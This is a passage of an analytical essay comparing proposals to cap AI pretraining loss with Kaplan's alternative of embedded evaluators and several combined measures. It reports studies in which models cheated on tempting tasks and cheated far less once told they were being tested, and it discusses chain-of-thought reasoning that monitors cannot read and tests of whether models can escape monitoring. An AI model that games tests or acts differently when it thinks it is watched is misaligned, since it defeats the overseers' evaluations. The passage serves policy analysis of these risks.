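Other evidence makes this a serious concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the sister model of Fable 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and 36% of Opus 5.5's, the investigators' tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

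peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct test. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

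The trend in Kaplan's table remains without Fable 5.2, since Opus 5.5 still scored well below Haiku 5.5, but only three models are left. The audit also doesn't test the main claim, because it compares different base models, whereas a cap would change how much reinforcement learning companies use. A better experiment would compare two models with the same ECI score, one built from a weak base model with a lot of reinforcement learning and the other from a strong base model with less. If the first did worse in the audit, that would be good evidence that a cap could backfire.

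The opposing worry is that stronger base models reason less visibly. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without a chain of thought as their loss falls. 机器之心 adds that OpenAI reported some decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request.

Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they watch. This only partly answers the concern, because a better monitor may detect more from a model's actions but can't read reasoning the model never wrote down. On balance, Kaplan still considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free.

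Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Pachocki's plan makes more sense if hidden reasoning is the main threat, and Kaplan's objection is stronger if faulty rewards are. If both are serious, companies would need to limit both stages of training.

### Research that continues under a cap

A cap on finished models also leaves companies free to improve their methods, which Lorica mentions as one of Anthropic's objections. The result is an overhang, a stock of unused advances that a company could apply all at once when the cap ends.

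Suppose companies stop at a loss of 0.70 for six months, while their research keeps lowering the loss they could reach by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's rate since February 2026. When the cap ends, they could train a model with a loss of about 0.62. They would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, and have no time to study the models in between. OpenAI may already have made a similar jump by accident, if gw is right that its loss fell steeply in 2026 because it applied two years of accumulated research.

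To prevent this, a limit would have to rise in small steps, with a period of testing at each one. Pachocki's idea of successive limits allows for that. But companies would have to keep to the schedule while knowing that they, and anyone who had stolen their methods, could already build something much better. Stein-Perlman expects the likelihood of theft by China to be enough to end the slowdown abruptly.

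Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies moved computing power away from research on new capabilities, they could later move it back. If they delayed releasing finished models, those models would be ready to release when the delay ended. In their view, an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Companies might also lift the limits gradually, or keep them.

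They would strongly prefer to restrict both training runs and improvements in pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay deployment. Restricting improvements in methods would address the overhang more directly but would be harder to audit, because a new idea is much easier to hide than a large training run.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures alongside it. As 机器之心 describes the plan, companies would measure a model's general ability after post-training, for example with ECI, and test whether the model can escape monitoring. They would also track how much AI is accelerating AI research and how much of that research people still direct.

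Using several measures requires a rule for combining them. Suppose a company had to stop when a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its score on Anthropic's version of ECI rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the loss limit and o3 only the ECI limit, so this rule would have caught both models, while a rule that required crossing both limits would have caught neither. Stopping when any limit is crossed is safer, but each added measure produces more false alarms, and companies would be tempted to argue that each alarm was an exception.

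Kaplan also wants evaluators embedded in the companies, with access similar to an employee's. They could test internal models that outsiders never see and that are most likely to accelerate AI research. Both companies have committed to this. Amodei raised another idea, a cooling-off period of some days between finishing a frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities.

The terms of evaluators' access will matter a great deal. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But an agreement between rivals shouldn't rely on an evaluator whose client can suppress bad news. The reviewers expected different terms for later work after Anthropic announced broader access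 for independent evaluators.

Embedded evaluators would also solve several problems with loss. They could score base models on sealed text, check whether a change in training had a good engineering reason, and see how much reinforcement learning followed. Pachocki's limit and Kaplan's evaluators therefore work better together.

Mowshowitz took a similar view of loss before Kaplan replied, calling it a good candidate for one of the measures the industry needs. He said it had two obvious problems, which were that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", and that differences between model families make it hard to compare or regulate. He still thought it highly useful and urged Anthropic, Google and others to publish their figures. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a specific alternative. Kaplan answered part of that complaint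 four days later by publishing Anthropic's curve and suggesting ECI.

### What would half speed be worth?

Ivanov's regression gives a rough idea of what a cap on loss alone might achieve. At a given loss, open-weight models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Ivanov concludes that if closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

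Suppose some dangerous ability lies 20 ECI points ahead. At 13.3 points a year, models would reach it in 18 months. At 6.9 points a year, they would take 35 months, so the cap would add 17 months. Ivanov's 95% interval for the remaining pace runs from 35% to 75% of the full pace, which in this example gives between 6 and 34 extra months.

The shorter end seems more likely if companies respond by moving people and computing power into reinforcement learning. Ivanov's estimate also does not account for companies that artificially raise their loss.

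Even six months could be valuable if researchers used them to develop a monitor that doesn't depend on written reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume. If he is right, the extra time could run out before companies reached Pachocki's milestone, and they would have to either extend the cap or cross the limit without the safeguard it was meant to guarantee.
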